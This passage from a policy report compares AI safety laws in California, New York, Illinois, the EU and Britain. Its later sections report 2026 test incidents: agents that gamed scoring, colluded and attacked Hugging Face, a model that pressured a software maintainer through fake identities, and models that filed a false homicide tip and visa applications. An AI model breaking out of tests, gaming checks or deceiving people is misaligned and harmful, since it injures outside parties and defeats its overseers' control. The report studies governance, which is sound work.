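OpenAI's most serious reported discussion of leaving California concerned a different dispute, over its plan to restructure its for-profit business. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed moving out of the state if officials blocked the plan. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The next month the attorney general allowed a revised restructuring and announced that OpenAI had committed to staying in California. A threat to leave can therefore help a company negotiate even when it would rather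 stay.

Some developers have supported the laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as public supporters of the Illinois bill and trade groups among its critics.

Evidence that companies will stay in states that pass these laws is still limited. Only California's law, SB 53, is in force, and it has been for less than a year. SB 1047, the bill that provoked the loudest warnings, never became law, and the laws that passed left out its harshest provisions. Companies that stayed under SB 53 might still have left under SB 1047.

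### Harmonization or dilution in New York

New York's legislators first passed a much tougher law than the one that will take effect. That version of the RAISE Act banned large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required a yearly independent audit, protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, and covered smaller models that developers had trained by distillation (teaching a new model to imitate a frontier model). Hochul's amendments removed all of these provisions and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

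The amendments also added requirements that developers publish a report on each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and report imminent dangers within 24 hours. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which California's regulator cannot do. The amended law also covers incidents with more than 50 victims, whereas the original covered only those with 100 or more.

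Hochul presented the changes as improving clarity and consistency. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The National Law Review quotes a description of the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states." Her complaint has some force, because the original ban left developers and courts to work out how much risk was unreasonable. Companies operating in both states also benefit from using the same definitions and documents.

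However, technology companies had pressed hard for a weaker law, and according to the New York Law Journal (2025), they and other interested parties led Hochul to soften it. Consistency with California also did not require most of the cuts. A developer could easily have obeyed both laws by publishing one framework for both states and hiring an auditor for New York. Removing the whistleblower section made New York's law less like California's, which has one. Hochul did keep New York's shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations, so the state was willing to differ from California on some points.

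The shared definitions and reports are harmonization. The loss of the audit, the release ban and the whistleblower section is dilution.

California legislators weakened SB 53 before New York copied its text. An earlier version required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and took assessments of internal use out of public view.

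This was still not a race to the bottom, because New York did not try to undercut California to attract its developers, and California did not loosen SB 53 in response. But once a leading state had passed a weaker law, companies could ask the next state to match it in the name of consistency, which can lower standards even if no company threatens to move.

### Illinois goes further

Illinois legislators included the audits and whistleblower protections that New York had dropped, whereas a race to the bottom should have led them to regulate more lightly than California and New York. The bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican support, although President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

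Illinois had little to lose from regulating frontier developers. None of the leading ones has its headquarters there, so few jobs were at risk, and a developer that stopped selling in the state would lose its customers there.

The audits have two weaknesses. First, auditors check whether a company has followed the law and a framework that the company writes itself. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the purpose of the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with precise promises. Second, developers choose and pay their auditors, much as drug companies can choose among Australian ethics committees. Illinois bans auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope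 to be rehired the next year.

The laws could also benefit people outside the three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states and in the rest of the country. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

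Critics of state regulation object to this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the magazine Reason that a state policy is no longer an experiment "once the fumes escape the hood". *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, argues that bills like California's and New York's could be unconstitutional because they impose costs on other states that far outweigh their local benefits. New York's law covers only models with some connection to the state, which may help the state defend it against that challenge.

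Critics fear that a few large states will set overly strict rules for everyone, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. Their objection about democracy is reasonable, since Texans can't vote for California's legislators. Their objection about cost is less convincing for these laws, which mostly require large companies to document their practices and report serious accidents. The White House has nevertheless urged Congress to override state AI laws.

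### Anthropic asks for court orders

In September 2026, Newsom signed an executive order giving a working group two months to propose ways of strengthening California's AI safety laws. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Anthropic's reply, a letter dated October 15. Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report dangers to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could be asked to pause the model's development, internal use or release.

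Anthropic also proposed that safety auditors work inside the leading companies and be paid from a state-run fund that the companies contribute to. This would address one weakness of the Illinois audits, which is that the company being audited pays the auditor. Large developers would publish risk reports at least every six months.

OpenAI sent its own recommendations five days later. It supported auditors inside companies and controls for shutting models down, but not court orders to block risky models. Anthropic agreed that companies should be able to shut models down quickly, but warned that a law limited to shutdowns could give false comfort.

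Anthropic had changed its position since 2024, when it asked legislators to remove most of the provisions in SB 1047 that allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred. Legislators then dropped the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before a disaster, though the bill would still have let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous conduct. Anthropic's new proposal would bring back that kind of early intervention and explicitly apply it to internal use.

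A company that asks its home state for tougher rules is doing the opposite of threatening to leave. It may have commercial reasons for asking. As Smuha observed of exporters, companies that already bear the cost of a rule want their competitors to bear it too, and Anthropic already publishes risk reports. But under the proposal, a court order could also stop Anthropic's own best model, which would be a serious loss for the company.

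The main difficulty would be speed. Evaluators would have to find the danger, the attorney general would have to be convinced, and a judge would have to weigh technical evidence that the developer mostly controls. If the court acted only after release, it might be too late to contain a model whose weights anyone could download.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also avoid release rules without relocating by keeping its model for internal use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Axios gives safety as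 the motive and does not suggest that the companies are trying to avoid state laws.

Keeping a dangerous model away from the public removes some risks, such as a customer asking it for help with a weapon, but the model could still escape control or attack other computers while employees are using it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The three laws cover internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. It must also explain how it reviews the dangers before using a model extensively inside the company. The duties to send risk summaries to the state and report critical incidents apply whether or not the public can use the model.

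The public learns much less, however. The detailed report on a new model is due only when the developer makes the model available to a third party, and in California and Illinois, giving it to outsiders for evaluation does not count. Without a release, the public would see the general framework but might never learn that a particular model exists. The risk summaries are confidential, and in California and Illinois the public cannot obtain them through records requests. A developer can also propose a reasonable schedule for submitting the summaries other than every three months.

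The laws also differ in how far they reach beyond each state's borders. New York's law requires a connection to the state, so a developer could probably keep an internal model outside the law's scope by training it elsewhere and giving no one in New York access. If employees in a New York office used the model for their work, the state could argue that the model was operating in New York.

California and Illinois apply their framework and reporting duties to a large developer's "frontier models" without requiring each model to be sold or used in the state. A company that sells one model in Chicago might therefore owe Illinois information about another that it uses only in Texas. The company could challenge that duty in court as an attempt to regulate conduct in another state. Moving out of California could give a developer a real legal advantage for models it uses only internally, but almost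 none for models it sells in California.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A company that was funded by investors and sold nothing could train a frontier model without counting as a large developer, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. It would not have to publish a framework or send summaries of internal risks. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the state would have little information to help prevent them.

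A state that learned of a dangerous internal model could fine the developer for breaking the developer's own framework or misleading the public, but none of the three current laws specifically allows the state to stop the model's use. SB 1047 would have banned such use when the risk was unreasonable, and Anthropic's proposal would let a court halt it. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to give an independent auditor the unredacted records needed to check how they manage these models.

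## The EU AI Act and models withheld from Europe

Like the American frontier laws, the EU's AI Act relies on developers wanting customers in the places it covers. Those laws apply in three states, while the AI Act applies in 27 countries with about 450 million people and gives regulators much stronger powers. Apple and Meta have both kept products out of Europe, although their complaints were mainly about privacy and competition law rather than the AI Act.

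### How the Act reaches developers abroad

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if it has no offices there. A developer that trains a model in Texas and offers it to customers in Germany must comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model reaches the market when it first becomes available in the EU, as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app.

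The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the three American laws. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold if they are as capable as the most advanced ones. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. It can argue that the model is less capable than the computing power suggests. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must

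- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Developers that publish their models' weights have the same duties. Unlike the American laws, the Act sets no revenue threshold for its heaviest duties.

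### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify what counts as a good evaluation or an adequate safeguard. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, fills in the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. They must write a safety framework, send the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) a report on each model before release, and usually let independent evaluators test the model. They must always consider four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. After an incident, a developer must send an initial report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity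 breach, and ten days for a death.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while other companies must convince the Commission by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the first list.

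Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The company still kept operating in Europe.

### Enforcement begins

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation, ordering corrections and imposing fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect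 AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). None of the three American laws gives a state this power.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

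In October, Euronews reported that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their models broke into other organizations' computers that summer (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office considered them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

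One difficulty is that the model with the broadest confirmed role in OpenAI's case was for internal research. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume such models fall outside the Act. On the Commission's reading, a model counts as placed on the market if a company's internal use of it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs part of a chatbot's customer service would probably qualify, but one that only attempts hacking exercises in a laboratory might not. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

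### What companies have kept from Europe

Companies were withholding AI products from Europe well before the Commission could enforce the model rules. These are prominent cases since 2024:

| Product | Withheld from | Company's reason | Law at issue | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus web app (Anthropic) | March 2024 | None known | Unclear | 71 days |
| Meta AI assistant | June 2024 | Ireland's privacy regulator asked Meta to postpone training on Facebook and Instagram posts | Privacy law | About 9 months |
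| Multimodal Llama models (Meta) | September 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Privacy law | No EU release known |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | October 2024 | Duty to open functions to competitors could harm privacy and security | Competition law | About 5 months |
| Sora video generator (OpenAI) | December 2024 | No specific law named | Unclear | About 12 weeks |
| Live Translation with AirPods (Apple) | September 2025 | Extra engineering to meet the same duty | Competition law | About 3 months |
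| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Release limited to selected partners | No EU law known | About 3 months for the EU's cybersecurity agency |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, limits how companies may use personal data, including to train models. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires the largest platforms to let competitors' products work with theirs.

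Companies have reasons to blame regulation for a delay even when regulation is only part of the cause. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, treated Apple's announcement as an admission that its AI features would shut out competitors. Apple may have had a real engineering problem and also wanted to put pressure on the Commission. Its threat to withhold the features gave it more time but did not win it an exemption, and it released them in 2025 while the law was still in force.

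Meta's case is more serious because it has lasted longer. The Llama 3.2 license barred European companies from using its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, and the Llama 4 license did the same in April 2025. Meta still let Europeans use products that other companies had built with the models. It told Axios in 2024 that it planned to release the multimodal models in Britain, where privacy law is nearly the same as the EU's. Meta therefore seems to have cared more about how regulators applied the law than about its wording.

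A larger study also suggests that privacy law has been the main legal obstacle. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and for Britain the figure was 7 percent. For Meta's releases, the EU figure was about 26 percent. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially rules on training with personal data, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

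The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. However, their data end before the Commission could fine anyone under the model rules, so the study cannot show how developers respond to enforcement. Its information on the reasons for delays also comes from public sources, including the companies' own explanations.

### The newest models in 2026

In the first five months of 2026, the four developers did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe. They did limit some models with unusual abilities to selected organizations. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after those organizations did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

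The US government also restricted European access. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and the version of Mythos for selected partners. It suggests that US security concerns might now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than European regulation. Loosening the AI Act would not address those concerns.

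Developers have strong commercial reasons to release a new model in Europe quickly. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's point that a frontier model earns back much of its cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball was criticizing American limits on access, but a company that withheld a model from Europe for three months would lose some of the same revenue. A threat to withhold a phone feature, which Apple can add later at little cost, is therefore more credible than a threat to withhold a company's best model.

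### Withholding a product is not the same as moving a test

None of the companies in the table is known to have moved a test out of Europe to avoid the AI Act. They had mostly developed these products in the United States and did not offer them to Europeans. Europeans who cannot use a product avoid its faults but also miss its benefits. If the product arrives later, they may gain from what the company learned from its first customers. But withholding a model does not protect Europeans from harm during testing, because a model that escapes from a test in California can attack a computer in Paris.

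The Act also gives developers little reason to move laboratory tests abroad, because it leaves early tests largely unregulated. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a laboratory in Paris that obeys other EU laws can run early tests about as freely as one in Austin. If the developer later offers the model in Europe, it must document how it trained and tested the model and assess risks that arose during development, but it may have no obligations under the Act if it never offers the model there.

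The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company that wants to try an unfinished AI system on the public therefore has a reason to begin outside the EU, much as Uber had a reason to begin outside California.

### One safety process for the world?

In their 2022 analysis of the Brussels effect, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that the Act would change what companies do outside Europe. They considered this especially likely for large American companies with products that the Act classifies as high-risk. The outcome depends largely on cost, because a company will apply the European standard worldwide if that costs less than making a separate version for Europe.

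Developers have handled safety evaluations roughly as this reasoning suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each apply one main safety framework worldwide, and none is known to have a weaker process for models it sells to Americans. A developer needs to find out only once whether a model can help someone build a weapon, no matter how many countries it sells the model in.

The AI Act cannot have been the original reason companies published safety frameworks, because it came into force only in August 2024. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Act may have made the frameworks harder to abandon, but that effect is difficult to separate from the effect of American laws because, as CSIS found, European and American rules have much the same requirements: a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to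 reduce the risks.

The evidence that European rules encourage developers to seek similar rules at home is weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that much of what he proposed had been law in Europe since August 2025. Smuha's account of exporters predicts such requests, but Amodei did not mention the EU, and Anthropic has its own reasons to want evaluators.

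Companies have treated Europe separately where that was easy to do. Apple could switch off a feature for European iPhones, and Meta needed only a paragraph in a license. Developers have also been slow to produce documents that only the EU requires. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found gaps even in the summaries of training data that companies had published. The Brussels effect therefore looks strongest where the Act requires work that developers were already doing, so it is hard to tell how much Europe has changed their behavior.

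### Did competition soften the Act?

The EU loosened parts of the AI Act in 2026, but not the duties for frontier models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on July 27, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

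The amendment also tightened the Act by banning, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexually explicit content. The Commission can now limit overlapping requirements for certain products already covered by other EU safety laws, if the overall level of protection does not fall.

Competition was part of the reason for the postponement. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models so that Europe could keep up in AI. The Commission refused at first, then in November proposed postponing only the high-risk rules. Another reason was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready.

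Supporters of lighter rules cite surveys such as one by the App Association, a trade group. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies in that survey said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44 percent in the United States. The gap may be real, but the AI Act probably explains little of it, because most of the high-risk rules had not taken effect.

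Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that announcing strict rules and then delaying them damages the EU's credibility without giving European companies the scale or capital they lack. Other critics object to both the original rules and the retreat from them. A study described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* calls the rules a "rigidity trap" because they are hard to adjust but easy to remove.

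Funcas has the better case on access to models. The EU postponed rules that had not kept any frontier model out of Europe. The privacy rules that did cause delays are covered by a separate Omnibus proposal, which the European Parliament was still considering in July 2026, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026).

The high-risk rules give some support to the theory of a race to the bottom, since European governments feared falling behind the United States and China. But six days after the amendment came into force, the Commission gained the power to fine frontier developers. The duties on frontier developers probably survived partly because they fall mainly on a few American companies, which must obey them to sell in Europe. The high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of European businesses, whose complaints matter more to European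 politicians.

### Britain's smaller market

Britain would run a greater risk than the EU of losing access to AI models if it passed a strict law of its own. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, note that Britain lacks the EU's "market-shaping power". Suppose that complying with a strict law costs a developer $100 million a year in either market, and that before this cost the developer makes an annual profit of $400 million in the EU and $80 million in Britain. It would comply in the EU and withdraw from Britain.

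The risk depends on how far British rules differ from European ones. If Britain accepted the safety reports that developers already write for the AI Office, the extra cost might be small, and a developer's threat to leave would be hard to believe. Britain would then gain little protection beyond what the EU already provides, but its regulator could demand documents and impose penalties without relying on Brussels.

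Britain also has some leverage as a host because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. A rule covering AI work done in Britain could apply even to work that never leads to a product. But Google could respond by moving future projects to California. Britain therefore has more to lose from regulating than Illinois, which regulates companies based elsewhere.

British governments have so far avoided the choice. From 2022 they asked existing regulators to supervise uses of AI rather than the development of models. In 2023 Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to study the most capable models, but passed no law requiring developers to cooperate with it. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to regulate those models. *The global race for AI* (Barfield, 2025) reports that by January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer was saying Britain should test AI before regulating it.

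This approach has given Britain good access to new models. It never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a widely used index of capabilities, and it had fewer delays than the EU under similar privacy law. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes the difference to the EU enforcing the rules more aggressively and clarifying them more slowly. Britain's record is therefore better evidence about how to apply privacy law than about the risks of regulating frontier models.

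Ritchie and colleagues recommend that a flexible regulator oversee the most advanced AI development, using broad principles rather than detailed rules. The regulator could relax a requirement that started to drive developers away, but developers would know this. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted an international agreement before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for a law.

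## AI tests in 2026 that caused harm outside the test

The EU AI Act exempts most laboratory testing, and no American state requires a permit for it. Yet during tests in 2026, several models attacked or tried to deceive uninvolved people.

The most serious cases came from tests of hacking ability. A tester builds a simulated network, hides a piece of data in it and tells the model to break in and find it. Testers usually switch off the public version's safeguards because they want to measure the model's full ability. Such a test is safe only if the model stays inside the simulation.

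### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a hacking test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform developers around the world use to share AI models and data. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI's software scored the test.

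The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the test environment and broke into several other outside computers before reaching Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, about nine days after the attack wound down.

OpenAI ran the test on its own systems and under its own safety procedures. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the state's incident-reporting requirement may not cover a break-in that injures nobody. OpenAI was also bound by security commitments in an agreement it signed when Attorney General Rob Bonta allowed it to restructure in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One of these commitments was an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

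On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's model testing was flawed and lacked proper oversight, as Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer. A coalition of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, also wanted an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

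Courts usually ask whether a company should have expected the general kind of harm that occurred, so the earlier training incidents that METR mentions may matter more to the case than the unknown flaw used in the attack. OpenAI can still argue that it could not have foreseen an attack through that flaw.

According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance, which in law means unreasonably interfering with rights that the whole public shares. Moving its tests to another state would probably help OpenAI only against the nuisance claim, which concerns how it ran the tests. California would find that claim harder to pursue if the tests and the people running them were in Texas. The deception claim depends on what the company told Californians, so it works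 much like a market-access rule.

### A British government test

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, had a similar failure. It was running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs between July 25 and 28. Nine of the 10 used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

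AISI had deliberately connected these agents to the internet, so they did not have to escape. The connection let them download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. No one had instructed the agents to leave real people alone. Britain has no law on how to contain such a test, so AISI was working to its own standards.

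Staff discovered the problem through a security alert on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and published its account on August 4. Its staff must now justify internet access for a test, and AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and a second AISI report, both published on October 23, examined why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. AISI had already found that a faulty prompt led some agents to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, but that agents in other runs went beyond the test even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it. Restricting the connection would therefore have been a better safeguard than improving the instructions.

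### False forms on government websites

Anthropic had problems with more ordinary tests too. On October 9, 2026, the company disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had submitted forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. A few of the cases came from internal use rather than tests.

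In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to think up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip, posing as a possible witness. The tip went to spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic had forbidden the model to create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that another test model sent the State Department 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

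Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. That is fair for these cases, though a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. The White House also responded. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that a federal task force now required AI companies to report security incidents and fix them. The task force's statement mentioned no penalties.

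### How long it took to find out

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, a private evaluator. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a fourth case, from January, came to light in August.

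| Action outside the test | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–12 | July 21 | About 10 days |
| Mythos 5 acts against a software project in AISI's test | July 25–28 | August 4 | 7–10 days |
| Claude sends police a false tip | July 18 | October 9 | 83 days |
| Claude sends its first visa application | May | October 9 | About 5 months |
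| Claude breaks into an organization's systems in an evaluation partner's test | January | September 9 | About 8 months |

When delays were long, most of the time passed before Anthropic noticed the incident. It found the false tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and published its report 11 days later. In the Irregular cases it found in July, Anthropic notified the victims within three days of identifying the last incident. The two organizations it managed to reach had not detected the break-ins.

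A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened these delays only slightly. A duty to monitor tests while they run would shorten them more, because victims may have no way to discover an incident themselves.

### Did anyone choose a lenient host?

There is no evidence that anyone chose the location of these tests for its lenient rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models as part of their ordinary work, and AISI is a British government body. Moving would also have gained them little, because California, Britain and the other likely hosts had no permit system for such tests.

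The incidents still matter to regulatory competition because a government that hosts an AI test with an internet connection may bear hardly any of the harm. Such a test can reach almost any computer in the world, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe could hit only people on Arizona's roads.

Suppose the harm from a test in Britain falls at random among the world's internet users, about 1 percent of whom live in Britain. In the earlier example of two states, a program caused harm of 2 under strict rules and 12 under light ones, and hosting it was worth 10. Strict rules would prevent harm of 10, but only 0.1 of that would have fallen on Britain, and the other 9.9 on people who cannot vote in British elections. If strict rules carried even a 2 percent risk of losing the program, Britain would lose 0.2 on average, twice the harm it would avoid.

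In practice the harm is less evenly spread. Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police and the State Department are all in the United States, as are the companies that ran those tests. The United States has so many technology companies and government websites that it would probably suffer a large share of the damage from tests run anywhere. Its national government therefore has more reason to be strict than California's or Britain's.

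California's behavior doesn't fit the simple calculation either, because it sued one of its best-known companies over an attack on a business based in New York. Bonta may have been thinking about the next incident, which could hit Californians, and an elected attorney general can gain from confronting a company that worries voters. No government publicly offered looser testing conditions in response to the incidents. But the host was never at risk of losing a test program to a rival, so the incidents don't show how it would behave under that threat.

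### Who tests models before release

Developers do most pre-release evaluation themselves. They have the model first, can test it repeatedly during training, and base their release decisions on the results. Outsiders also take part, mostly by invitation.

The UK's AISI is the most established government evaluator. Developers voluntarily give it early versions of models and let it switch off some safeguards. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would sabotage safety research. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 its predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. President Trump's order in the spring of 2026 also asked companies to submit models for testing voluntarily.

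Some private evaluators, like Irregular, build test environments and help developers run them. METR also investigates incidents, but what it can examine and publish depends heavily on the developer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI decided which dates and questions METR could examine, and it could remove any nonpublic information from the published report. METR wrote that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of the Irregular incidents, including interviews with employees, who may share confidential information. That agreement runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic must consent to any extension.

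The EU's AI Office can demand access to models on the European market, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. But neither measure gives outside evaluators a general right to test a new model before its developer starts using it internally.

### Shopping for an easier evaluator

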